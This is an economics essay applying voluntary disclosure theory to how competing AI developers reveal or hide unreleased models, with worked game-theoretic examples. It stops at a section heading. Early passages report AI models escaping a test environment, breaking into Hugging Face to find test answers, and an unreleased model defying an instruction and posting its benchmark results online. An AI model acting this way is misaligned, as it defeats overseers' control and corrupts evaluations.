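# Voluntary disclosure theory applied to competing AI developers

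## What AI developers know that outsiders do not

Voluntary disclosure theory, a branch of information economics, studies when a party with private information will reveal it without being required to. Economists developed the theory for sellers who know the quality of their goods and managers who know the state of their firms. It also fits AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, known as frontier models. A developer has a working model weeks or months before selling it, and never sells some of its models. Until a model is on sale, the public knows only what the developer discloses or what leaks.

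### The gap between internal and released models

In November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. In it, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, have unreleased models "far more powerful" than those the public can use, though she does not quantify the difference. She wrote that both companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release. Her evidence is the word of more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described breakthroughs that had shocked researchers and models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests.

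The companies' replies were narrower, and neither gave the size of the gap. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and mentioned delays to a recent model's pretraining, the first, large-scale stage of training.

Both companies have since confirmed part of the story. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they wrote that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Shortly before that, OpenAI had published a chart of its models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text or code (lower is better). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026)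 interprets the chart as showing a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model, but warns that the measure covers only pretraining and so misses at least half the picture. It is therefore on the record that stronger internal models exist, but the evidence for how much stronger they are still comes mostly from what unnamed employees told a reporter.

Internal capability is what a developer's best unreleased model can do. Deployment lag is the time between a developer having a capability and outsiders being able to observe it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in October that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June. By that account, the lag was about four months for the general public and shorter for anyone Anthropic gave earlier access.

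The lag may well grow. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though Tech Trenches says the pause covers only some newer models. Mills reports that people inside both companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether and keep them for internal use. Under that policy, the lag would have no end date, and outsiders could learn very little about the frontier from products.

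### What there is to disclose

The least a developer can reveal about a stronger model is that it exists. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, when it admitted that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, to find the answers to the test. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was identified only as "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

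A developer can go further and reveal how capable the model is, using test scores or measurements such as log-perplexity. Labs typically treat pretraining metrics like log-perplexity as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so OpenAI's chart drew attention.

Developers also know what data, computing power and algorithms went into a model and, more recently, how much of the design work AI systems did themselves. Rivals can use this knowledge most directly, and OpenAI disclosed little of it alongside the chart. The company wrote that AI had made meaningful design contributions to its most recent models but did not say what they were.

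Finally, a developer can reveal what it found when it tested or used the model, including dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. It can disclose these findings separately from news about capability. Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI appears to have disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened. Two months before the disclosure, it had celebrated the same model's mathematical results without mentioning any misbehaviour.

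The joint statement on cryptography shows how precisely a developer can choose what to disclose. It reveals that the models exist and what they helped to find, but withholds the methods and the "exact discovery timelines". Anyone who had those dates could work out much of the deployment lag.

### Who hears it, and what they do

A developer's gains and losses from disclosure depend on who reacts to it. Disclosure theorists call a party that reacts an audience, and an AI developer has at least five audiences.

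Even customers, the friendliest audience for news of a stronger model, can react in ways that hurt the developer. The news can win a contract, but it can also persuade a buyer to wait for the new model instead of buying the current one.

Investors reprice a company after a disclosure. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to an Associated Press story published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The announcement may not explain the whole rise. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding the stock at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Disclosures can also unsettle markets, as a week of conflicting warnings about encryption did, according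 to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

Rivals use the news to judge how far ahead or behind they are, and may change their spending, release dates or research plans. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the essay that accompanied the chart, concedes that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival would learn a lot from news of a four-month lead.

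Regulators and other parts of government can restrict a developer, help it, or warn everyone else. After Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government, the National Security Agency publicly warned of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The two companies also consulted the government closely on what to tell the public and when, so the government took part in the next disclosure after receiving the first.

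Attackers, whether criminals or foreign intelligence services, could use a description of how a model broke a cipher as instructions, and the companies gave none. But even attackers who learn only that a powerful model exists know that its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are worth stealing.

A public statement reaches all five audiences at once. Customers and investors tend to reward a developer for looking strong, while the other three may penalize it. Developers can partly avoid this conflict by disclosing information privately. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of their internal models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier draft would have made these reports public, but Transformer reports that legislators dropped the requirement after fierce opposition from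 companies. The law also sets no minimum for what a report must contain, so developers have to file one, but most of what they disclose in it is voluntary.

Voluntary disclosure theory is about the developer's decisions, so it does not cover the leaks to Axios, which employees decided to make themselves. It can treat the two companies' responses as choices.

### The disclosure game

Economists model this situation as a game between a developer and an audience. The developer's private information is called its type, written $t$. In most of what follows, the type is the developer's internal capability, and a higher $t$ means a stronger unreleased model. The basic game has four steps.

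1. The developer learns its type. The audience knows only which types are possible and how likely each one is.
2. The developer either discloses $t$ or stays silent. It cannot lie, and disclosing costs it nothing.
3. The audience updates its beliefs. After a disclosure its estimate of the type is simply $t$. After silence its estimate is $E[t \mid \text{silence}]$, the average type among developers that would have stayed silent.
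4. The audience acts on its estimate, by buying, investing or regulating, and payoffs follow. The audience does better the closer its estimate is to the truth. The developer's payoff depends on what the audience has come to believe.

If the developer wants the estimate to be as high as possible, as it would when facing only investors, its decision in the second step is a comparison of two numbers. It discloses when

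$$t > E[t \mid \text{silence}],$$

that is, when the truth is better than what the audience would otherwise assume. The awkward part is the right-hand side. What silence means depends on which types keep silent, and which types keep silent depends on what silence means.

Game theorists resolve the circle by looking for an equilibrium: a set of strategies and beliefs that fit each other. Each type's choice must be the best one available given how the audience will read it, and the audience's reading must be correct given what the types actually do. (The technical name is perfect Bayesian equilibrium.)

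An invented example shows how to test whether a disclosure strategy and the audience's belief fit together. Let a developer's type be the number of months by which its internal model is ahead of its released one, with all leads from 0 to 12 equally likely. Suppose that developers with a lead of more than six months disclose it and the rest say nothing. The silent developers then have an average lead of three months, so an audience that hears nothing should guess three, not the overall average of six. But a developer with a lead of five months would then do better to disclose, because it could prove that its lead is longer than the audience assumes. Its strategy no longer fits the belief, so the proposed arrangement is not an equilibrium. Repeating this correction until no developer wants to change its strategy produces unraveling, in which the audience treats silence as the worst possible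 news.

The example reverses if the developer wants a low estimate of its lead, as one worried mainly about regulators might. The types with the longest leads then have a motive to stay silent. It is also unclear how much of this reasoning real audiences do. Equilibrium requires them to interpret silence correctly, which is difficult for a customer who may not know that the developer had anything to disclose.

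### Claims that the audience can check

The second step of the game relies on the strong assumption that the developer can withhold information but cannot lie about it. This holds when the information is verifiable, meaning that the audience can check what the developer discloses. A mathematical proof produced by an unreleased model comes close, since a competent reader can check it without seeing the model. The opposite is cheap talk, a claim that a developer can make freely and nobody can check. Examples are "our next model is astonishing" and, in principle, "our next model frightens us".

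Much of what developers say about their internal models falls between verifiable disclosure and cheap talk. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures are precise, but outsiders cannot recompute them because the company measured them on its own internal code. Anthropic's pretraining delay is even harder to check. As Tech Trenches observes, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training begins. But the blog also notes that, in the filing for its share sale, Anthropic had already told prospective investors of a delay of more than a month. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so the blog's sceptical author concludes that something did change. That risk makes the claim somewhat more credible than it would be in an essay, where it would be close to cheap talk.

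Outside inspection is another way to make a claim checkable. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate is more credible than the same claim from Anthropic would be, even though Anthropic chose to invite METR.

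Checking can establish that a statement is true without establishing that it is complete. In the disclosure game, a developer that cannot lie can still omit information. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says of his own company's safety documents, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

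### Disclosing is not releasing

Disclosing information about a model changes what the audience believes, while releasing the model changes what people can do. Release earns revenue and lets customers and rivals test the developer's claims, which makes it a very thorough form of verification. It also puts the model within reach of people who will misuse it. A developer can therefore have good reasons to withhold a model that don't apply to information about it. Anthropic and OpenAI took the approach of disclosing information while withholding the model, in part, with the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses.

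The distinction matters more as the lag lengthens. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". When a developer does hold a model back, outsiders lose the easiest way to judge it and must rely on what the developer chooses to tell them. Its competitors hear the same disclosures, and they may be a few months behind or may be ahead with unreleased models of their own. Under those conditions, do competing developers reveal what they have or hide it?

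## Why silence gives the secret away when disclosure is free

Two papers answer that question for the simplest case. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller without competitors could hide poor quality by saying nothing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer. Both concluded that any attempt to hide fails because of unraveling, provided that disclosure is free and buyers can check it.

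Grossman thought the result fairly obvious for a market that any seller can enter, because good sellers will want to stand out from bad ones. He found it remarkable that the result also holds for a monopolist. He had new products in mind, because buyers know least about them and the fastest innovator is often the only seller for a while. A developer with a model that nobody else can match is in much the same position.

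### Five developers

Suppose five developers have internal capability levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The audience knows the five levels but not which developer has which. Each developer can prove its level at no cost or stay silent, and each wants the audience's estimate of its level to be as high as possible.

If all five stay silent, the audience's best guess for each of them is the average, 3. The developers at 4 and 5 are worth more than that, so they disclose. The silent group is now 1, 2 and 3, and its average is 2. The developer at 3 had nothing to gain from disclosing before, but now the audience underrates it, so it discloses too. The developer at 2 then discloses for the same reason.

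| Silent developers | Audience's estimate of each | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

The last developer neither gains nor loses by disclosing. The audience knows its level either way.

These rounds are steps in an argument and need not take time. An audience that can follow the argument will assign a 1 to any silent developer from the start, and developers who expect this will disclose immediately. Grossman stresses that buyers need no past experience with the seller to reason this way. They only have to ask what kind of seller would profit from saying nothing.

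Vague statements don't help the seller either. In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples and says it contains at least six. Buyers should conclude it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, if a developer says its internal model scores "above 60%" on a test, the audience should assume a score barely above 60%.

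### The general proof

With five levels the argument ends after a few rounds, but with a continuous range of types it never ends. In the earlier example of leads from 0 to 12 months, the audience's estimate of a silent developer's lead starts at six months and halves every round, to three and then one and a half, without ever reaching zero. A proof has to show that the estimate cannot settle above the bottom of the range.

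Let the type $t$ range from $a$ to $b$ with density $f$, and let $F(s)$ be the probability that a type is below $s$. Write $s$ for the audience's estimate after silence, $E[t \mid \text{silence}]$. Developers with types above $s$ disclose, so the silent ones are those at or below $s$. In equilibrium the audience's estimate must match the true average of that group:

$$s = E[t \mid t \le s] = \frac{1}{F(s)}\int_a^s t\,f(t)\,dt.$$

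But almost every type in the group is below $s$, so replacing $t$ with $s$ inside the integral makes it larger:

$$\frac{1}{F(s)}\int_a^s t\,f(t)\,dt \;<\; \frac{1}{F(s)}\int_a^s s\,f(t)\,dt = s.$$

Together the two lines require $s$ to be smaller than itself, which is impossible, so the estimate cannot exceed $a$. Smith gives the proof in this form in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. The best silent type is always better than the average silent type, so it discloses, and the next-best type then faces the same choice. When all types are equally likely, the condition reduces to $s = (a+s)/2$, which holds only when $s=a$.

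Full disclosure, by contrast, is stable. If every developer discloses, the audience never observes silence, but it can assume that any silent developer would be the worst type, $a$. Given that assumption, no developer gains by staying silent.

Milgrom reaches the same conclusion by a different route. Any developer can secure an accurate estimate by disclosing everything, so in equilibrium the audience cannot underrate any type. The audience's estimates must also be right on average, because its beliefs are correct in equilibrium. It therefore cannot overrate any type either, and every estimate must be exact. This argument doesn't rely on a threshold, so it also covers partial reports and vague claims.

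Developers can still keep their secrets if the audience decides to ignore whatever they tell it. They then have no reason to disclose, and neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Milgrom rejects this outcome as unreasonable because a buyer who is shown precise and relevant evidence would not ignore it. His definition of equilibrium therefore requires the buyer to act on any report, even an unexpected one. An audience that dismisses everything AI companies publish as hype would fail this requirement, and developers facing it could keep quiet without harming their reputations.

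### What the proof assumes

The mathematics is short because the result follows almost directly from five assumptions. Each may or may not hold for AI developers.

Grossman says that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly. Publishing a test score costs a developer almost nothing, but rivals may profit from reading it. Grossman also counts the effort of making the audience understand. A doctor might have to put a patient through medical school to explain his work on ulcers, and some technical facts about an AI model are no easier to convey to a customer.

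Milgrom modelled a salesman who has several independent pieces of data but can present only a few, because the buyer can take in only so much. In equilibrium, the salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a developer has run ten tests but can report only three, and it reports scores of 90, 85 and 80. A sceptical reader should conclude that the other seven scores are 80 or lower, so reporting only the best results does not mislead the reader.

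**The audience can check claims**, even if only after the sale. In Grossman's example, a diamond seller can state a stone's weight and promise to take it back if it is lighter. Releasing an AI model similarly lets the audience check the developer's claims, but they can never do so if the developer keeps the model internal for good.

The evidence must also be precise enough to separate one type from another. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) gives the example of a job applicant whose degree proves he is skilled but not whether he is a financial analyst or an accountant. In the best equilibrium for the applicant, the employer learns whether he is skilled but cannot always tell his profession. A developer may likewise be able to prove that its model is strong but not how strong.

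**The audience knows that the developer is informed.** The buyers in the apple example know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom goes further and assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If a developer might not have run a test, its silence about the result is harder to interpret. Outsiders can reasonably assume that a developer has some idea of how good its best model is, but they have less reason to assume that it has tested the model for every dangerous ability.

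**Every type wants the audience to think it more capable.** This is plausible when the audience is investors, but much less so when it is regulators. The assumption can also fail when the disclosure is about something other than capability. *Information Unraveling Revisited* (Celik 2014) studies features that buyers rank differently, such as a hotel's location or a wine's sweetness. In its model, buyers always learn how far a product is from the average taste but may not learn in which direction. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the average buyer's ideal is 0.5, a seller at 0.3 may report only that the product is between 0.3 and 0.7. Buyers deduce that it is at either 0.3 or 0.7. An AI model's caution in answering risky questions might be such a feature, since some customers want more of it and others want less.

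The developer must also gain something from being believed. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) examines cases in which the party disclosing gains nothing. In one, a buyer can prove how much she values a good before a monopolist sets its price. If she does, the monopolist charges her exactly that amount, so she gains nothing from the purchase. Full disclosure is still a possible equilibrium, but so are partial disclosure and complete silence. A developer could face this problem when negotiating with the only supplier of a chip it needs, because evidence that its next model will be very profitable would give the supplier a reason to charge more.

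Every step of the argument assumes that the audience reads silence sceptically. If people instead take silence to mean that a developer is average, the weaker half of developers can hide by staying silent. Economists can test this assumption directly by watching how people respond when someone withholds information from them.

### Do people treat no news as bad news?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether silence gives the secret away when disclosure is free. Participants played a simple game in which a sender could choose to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acted. The researchers also asked both sides to state their beliefs, to distinguish mistaken readings of silence from careless choices.

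Unraveling was incomplete because senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. So the senders who kept quiet generally understood the game and were responding to receivers who were not suspicious enough of silence.

The receivers' actions also matched their stated beliefs, which suggests that they were not just choosing carelessly. Many overestimated the senders who had said nothing. Jin and colleagues describe them as "insufficiently skeptical" without repeated feedback. This fits poorly with Grossman's claim that buyers need no experience to interpret silence correctly. People in the laboratory seem to have needed to learn this by finding out what silent senders had been hiding.

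AI audiences get that kind of feedback slowly. When a developer releases a model months after finishing it, outsiders can then work out what the company had been withholding. They learn less if the developer does not say when it finished the model, and almost nothing if it never releases the model. Professional traders of AI companies' shares are probably more sceptical than the experiment's participants, but the experiment gives no direct evidence about them.

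A small calculation shows how much a naive audience matters. Return to the developers with leads of 0 to 12 months, and suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the audience always takes silence to mean the overall average of six months. The rest interpret silence correctly. If a developer cares about the average of these estimates, the disclosure threshold $s$, the lead at which it is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, satisfies

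$$s = 6\lambda + (1-\lambda)\frac{s}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{12\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The first term is the naive share's estimate. The second is the estimate of the sceptical share, who know that silent developers have leads between 0 and $s$. If a fifth of the audience is naive, developers with leads of less than two months stay silent. If half is naive, the threshold rises to four months, and if everyone is naive it is six. The figures are only an illustration, but they show that unraveling weakens gradually as an audience becomes less sceptical. Naivety protects only the weaker developers. Those with leads of more than six months disclose whatever the share of naive people, because even naive people would underestimate their leads if they stayed silent.

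Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret, because sellers may have several reasons to disclose or keep quiet. Celik points to Hotwire and Priceline, which sell hotel rooms without revealing the hotel's name or exact location until the customer has paid. Booking this way doesn't show that customers are naive, because they know the site is hiding something, and some will not care much which hotel they get.

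Company forecasts suggest the opposite pattern. Smith reports a finding by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) that managers publish bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain. Sceptical investors could partly explain this, but managers may also want a reputation for openness, or fear that shareholders will sue if bad news comes out late. Neither motive appears in the basic model, where the manager cares only about the market's immediate reaction.

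### More than one developer

The 1981 models have a single informed party, whereas AI developers compete with rivals that also have secrets. Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) extended the analysis beyond a single seller. When competitors see a disclosure, it changes their actions as well as customers' beliefs, so the result depends on whether the competitors' reaction helps or hurts the discloser.

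Disclosure helps in the following example, which uses a standard model of competition with invented numbers. Two developers each choose how much computing service to sell, and the price per unit is 12 minus their combined output. Everyone knows that the second developer has no running costs. The first developer's internal model costs either 0 or 3 per unit to run, with equal probability, and only that developer knows which.

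If the first developer stays silent whatever its cost, the second can't tell whether that cost is low or high, and sells 4.5 units. A low-cost first developer then earns a profit of about 14.1. If it proves that its cost is zero, the second developer expects stronger competition and cuts its output to 4, which raises the first developer's profit to 16. So the low-cost type discloses. Silence then reveals a high cost, and the second developer raises its output to 5. The second developer learns the first's cost either way, through the same unraveling as before, but with a rival in place of the customer.

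Under Smith's general condition, unraveling still occurs when good news for the discloser is neutral or bad news for its competitors and leads them to produce less. He suggests that significant progress in developing a technology may be news of this kind. When the news encourages competitors instead, disclosing it carries a proprietary cost. It is not obvious which case describes an AI breakthrough, because a rival that learns it is behind might give up some of the market or spend more to catch up.

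Seidmann and Winter (1997) relaxed a different assumption by letting what the informed party wants the audience to believe depend on its own type. Full disclosure then requires what later papers call a worst-case type. Ali and colleagues define the condition to mean that, for any statement, however vague, the audience can assume some type that is worse than the truth for everyone able to make the statement, so that they would all rather reveal their true type than be taken for the assumed one. In the basic model, the worst-case type is the least capable developer consistent with the statement.

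Seidmann and Winter's condition can hold even when developers do not all want the highest possible estimate. Suppose each developer wants the audience to believe it is exactly one level better than it is, and the audience assumes that any silent developer is at level 1. A developer at level 4 wants an estimate of 5. It discloses, because the estimate will then be only one level too low instead of four. No developer at any other level would do better by staying silent.

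The condition fails when weak and strong developers each want to be mistaken for the other. For example, a laggard may want investors to think it is a leader, while a leader may want regulators to think it is a laggard. The laggard stays silent if the audience assumes that silent developers are leaders, and the leader stays silent if the audience assumes they are laggards, so no assumption about silence makes both disclose. Adding more sellers does not by itself stop unraveling, but unraveling can fail when developers want different things from the same audience.

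### What the pure model predicts for AI

If all the assumptions held, every developer except perhaps the least capable would publish the capability of its best internal model. Each would give an exact figure, because the audience would assume the lowest value in any range. Each would also publish as soon as it knew the figure, because any delay would be a period of silence.

A developer's best internal model is at least as good as the one it sells, so the worst type in AI is a developer with nothing better than its current products. A sceptical audience would assume that a silent developer is of this type. Any developer with a stronger model would therefore want to disclose it, and the deployment lag would stop concealing capability. Customers would still have to wait months for the model itself, but nobody would have to rely on unnamed employees to learn that it existed.

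The model also makes mandatory disclosure redundant. As Celik explains, a rule that forces sellers to reveal quality changes nothing if they already reveal it voluntarily. But the theorem assumes that sellers' statements are true, so it still requires a ban on lying or a guarantee that buyers can enforce.

Grossman argued that broad disclosure laws can even do harm when disclosure is free. Sellers who fear a lawsuit for leaving something out will publish so much that buyers may no longer be able to find the facts that matter. But he thought a law appears useful when buyers do not know what to ask. Buyers who do know can ask for the facts they need and draw their own conclusions from a refusal. Outsiders may well be unable to do this with unreleased AI models, since they cannot ask about an ability they have never imagined. Grossman urged readers to treat his conclusion against disclosure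 laws with "extreme caution", because it might not hold once disclosure has costs or affects third parties.

The politics of California's SB 53 suggest the caution is warranted. In the pure model, a developer would have no reason to resist a rule making its reports on internal models public, since it would either publish the information anyway or be known to have the worst results. The companies that fought such a rule evidently expected to lose something by publication.

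## Disclosure costs and proprietary information

The accounting theorist Verrecchia (1983) added that expected loss to the theory by making disclosure costly in the game that Grossman and Milgrom had studied. He found that unraveling then stops partway. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains that the cost arises because someone can use the information to harm the company. Competitors are the usual example, and economists call the loss a proprietary cost.

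### Verrecchia's threshold

Let a developer's capability $t$ lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and let disclosure cost a fixed amount $c$. A developer that proves its capability ends up with $t - c$, the audience's estimate minus the cost. A silent developer pays nothing and gets the audience's estimate of silent developers. If everyone above a threshold $s$ discloses, the silent ones lie between 0 and $s$, and their average is $s/2$. The developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent, so

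$$s - c = \frac{s}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s = 2c.$$

The figures below illustrate the formula.

| Cost of disclosing | Who stays silent | Audience's estimate of a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody, except perhaps the worst | 0 |
| 0.1 | the lowest 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | the lowest 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 or more | everyone | 0.5 |

Suppose disclosure costs 0.1 and the audience assumes that a developer worth 0.15 is worth only 0.1. Disclosing would leave the developer with 0.05 instead of 0.1, so it stays silent. If disclosure were free, the developer would reveal its true value and the next-weakest developer would follow, but the cost stops this chain.

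For other distributions, the condition is $s - c = E[t \mid t \le s]$. Smith shows that nobody discloses once the cost equals or exceeds the gap between the best type and the average type. In the example, that gap is 0.5. Verrecchia used a normal distribution, which has no best type, so in his model some news is always good enough to be worth the cost.

The audience understands this and is right on average, but it can't tell, as Zhu puts it, whether a silent manager has bad news or good news that doesn't justify the expense. Since disclosure doesn't raise the average estimate, developers as a group gain nothing by paying for it. With a cost of 0.1, four in five developers disclose, so the average loss across all developers is 0.08. Smith notes that a company would rather commit to never disclosing, although society may not lose if the cost to the company is a gain to its rivals.

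The effect of a disclosure cost depends on its size relative to how much the audience has to learn. Suppose a developer's tests are so noisy that a published result can only move the audience's estimate between 0.25 and 0.75. The same cost of 0.1 then leads 40% of developers to withhold their results, instead of 20%. Verrecchia derived the general form of this result in 1990. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, gives the intuition that withholding precise information harms a company more. But the result depends on the model, and Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, acknowledges that later authors derived the opposite.

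Costs can also fall over time, because a secret is worth less once competitors have caught up. Zhu suggests that this could explain why companies delay some announcements. If the cost fell from 0.25 to 0.1 over six months, and we treat each date as a separate game, developers between 0.2 and 0.5 would stay silent at first and disclose later. That would add to the deployment lag even if the model had not changed.

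### The wrong developers stay silent

Verrecchia's model does not explain why a leading developer would stay silent. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the strongest developer gets 0.9 by disclosing and 0.1 by staying silent, so it gains more from disclosure than any other developer. As in the model without costs, the silent developers are the weak ones, though there are more of them. An investor who relied on the model would conclude that a developer that says nothing about its internal models is in the bottom fifth. The employees who spoke to Axios described the opposite, with leading companies holding unreleased models far stronger than their products.

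Raising the fixed cost can't stop only the leader from disclosing, since a cost high enough to stop the leader stops everybody. Smith reports that economists commonly criticise the model for making the cost independent of the company's value. Verrecchia did consider a cost that grows as the news departs further from what the market expected, in either direction. To stop only the strongest developers from disclosing, the cost would have to rise faster with capability than the reward for being believed does. The cost of attracting thieves or regulators might rise this way.

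A proprietary cost arises from how competitors respond to a disclosure, so a model can derive the cost from their behavior instead of assuming it. Verrecchia writes that once we know a cost is proprietary, showing how it arises may add little insight. For AI developers, it adds at least the insight that competitors' reactions can benefit the developer that discloses.

### When rivals react in the market

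The previous section's example of two developers selling computing service was such a case, because proof of a low running cost led the competitor to sell less.

Now suppose the private information is about demand. Neither developer has running costs, and the price per unit is a fixed number minus their combined output. That number is 15 when demand is high and 9 when it is low, with equal probability, and only the first developer knows which. If it says nothing in either case, the second developer plans for the average and sells 4 units. The first then earns about 30 when demand is high and about 6 when it is low. If the first proves that demand is high, the second sells 5 units and the first earns only 25. If it proves that demand is low, the second sells 3 units and the first earns 9. The first developer therefore wants to disclose demand only when it is low.

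But the first developer can't hide good news for long. If it publishes whenever demand is low, the second developer will take silence to mean that demand is high. Disclosure unravels again, this time starting with the bad news. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, found that a company in this position discloses almost everything when competitors are sure the company is informed. When competitors think the company is unlikely to know anything, it can withhold good news and disclose most of the bad.

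Both examples assume that developers choose how much to sell and let the market set the price, which economists call Cournot competition. In Bertrand competition, developers choose prices, and the incentives to disclose reverse. If a developer discloses strong demand, its competitors raise their prices, which lets the developer charge more too. If it discloses low costs, its competitors expect it to cut its price, so they cut theirs.

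| Good news about | Developers choose quantities | Developers choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for everyone's products | The rival sells more, so disclosure hurts | The rival charges more, so disclosure helps |
| The discloser's own costs | The rival sells less, so disclosure helps | The rival charges less, so disclosure hurts |

Darrough points out that the essential difference is whether the news concerns the whole market or only the company that has it, not whether it concerns cost or demand. A developer's discovery that businesses will pay heavily for automated programming is good news for every developer. A model that only one developer has is more like a low cost, since it makes that developer a more dangerous competitor without enlarging the market.

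Whether the developer should want competitors to hear about the model then depends on how they compete. Smith suggests that competition is better described as being over quantities when production is inflexible, and over prices when it is flexible. AI has some of each. A developer must order data centres long before it can use them, and one that is short of computing power gains little from price cuts that attract customers it can't serve. But a developer can change the price of access to a model overnight. Competitors who hear about a strong internal model might build less or start a price war, and we can't tell from the theory which they would do.

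When companies compete on price, their secrecy about costs depends heavily on how similar their products are. Darrough calculated how often a company would disclose its costs if competitors knew that it had this information. She measured similarity on a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for perfect substitutes. For one set of assumed values, companies almost always disclose at 0.4, about 75% of the time at 0.8 and less than 5% of the time at 0.99. Unraveling fails because companies with very low costs and some with very high costs stay silent, so a competitor can't be sure which kind a silent company is. If customers see the leading AI models as interchangeable, their developers should be very reluctant to reveal what the models cost to run.

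That conclusion assumes that costs are set by chance. In *Disclosing Endogenous Cost Information*, Jiang and Xiong (2025) instead let companies lower their costs by investing, as AI developers do when they look for cheaper ways to run a model. Companies then disclose their costs whether they compete on price or quantity. When they compete on price, disclosure reassures each company that the other is not investing aggressively, so both invest less and keep prices higher, which hurts customers. When they compete on quantity, each discloses to show the other how much it has invested, and both invest too much. They would earn more if neither disclosed, but each has an incentive to disclose regardless of what the other does.

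So changing a single assumption reverses the prediction in the bottom right of the table. Smith and Verrecchia both warn that results in this literature are very sensitive to such details, and Smith adds that this makes the models hard to test. The table alone is not enough to predict an AI developer's behaviour, but it shows that one would need to know how competitors will respond to the particular piece of news.

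### Leaders that hide their plans

A company's actions may also reveal what it knows. *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage* (Matsuno, 2024) studies a market leader that knows more about demand than its follower but cannot prove what it knows. The leader chooses how much to produce and whether to publish that plan, which is binding once published.

Publishing a large production plan can help a leader by giving its follower a reason to produce less, since much of the market is already taken. But the follower also infers that demand is high, which is a reason to produce more. To avoid encouraging the follower, the leader would have to publish a smaller plan than it would like. In Matsuno's model, this distortion reduces the leader's profit so much that a leader forced to publish earns less than the follower.

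A leader that can choose whether to publish does so only when demand is low. When demand is high, it produces what it wants and stays silent. The follower infers from the silence that demand is high but can't tell how high. Verrecchia's fixed cost could not produce this pattern, in which the companies with the best news stay silent. Leaders also publish less often as the products become closer substitutes.

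If the leader cares about its share price as well as its profits, it may instead publish only when its news is middling. But Matsuno finds no equilibrium in which only leaders with the best news publish, even if they care almost only about the share price. A leader with weaker news would copy a stronger leader's plan to impress investors, even though this would reduce its profit.

Car makers treat the disclosure of production and delivery plans as a choice. Matsuno notes that Toyota regularly publishes the number of vehicles it intends to build, while BMW published its expected deliveries of electrified vehicles in 2021 and stopped the next year. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is probably an order for chips or electricity. A very large order suggests the developer has seen something in its internal models that it expects customers to want. The developer may have trouble keeping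 the order secret, though, because suppliers and investors have their own reasons to talk about it.

### Investors and rivals in the same audience

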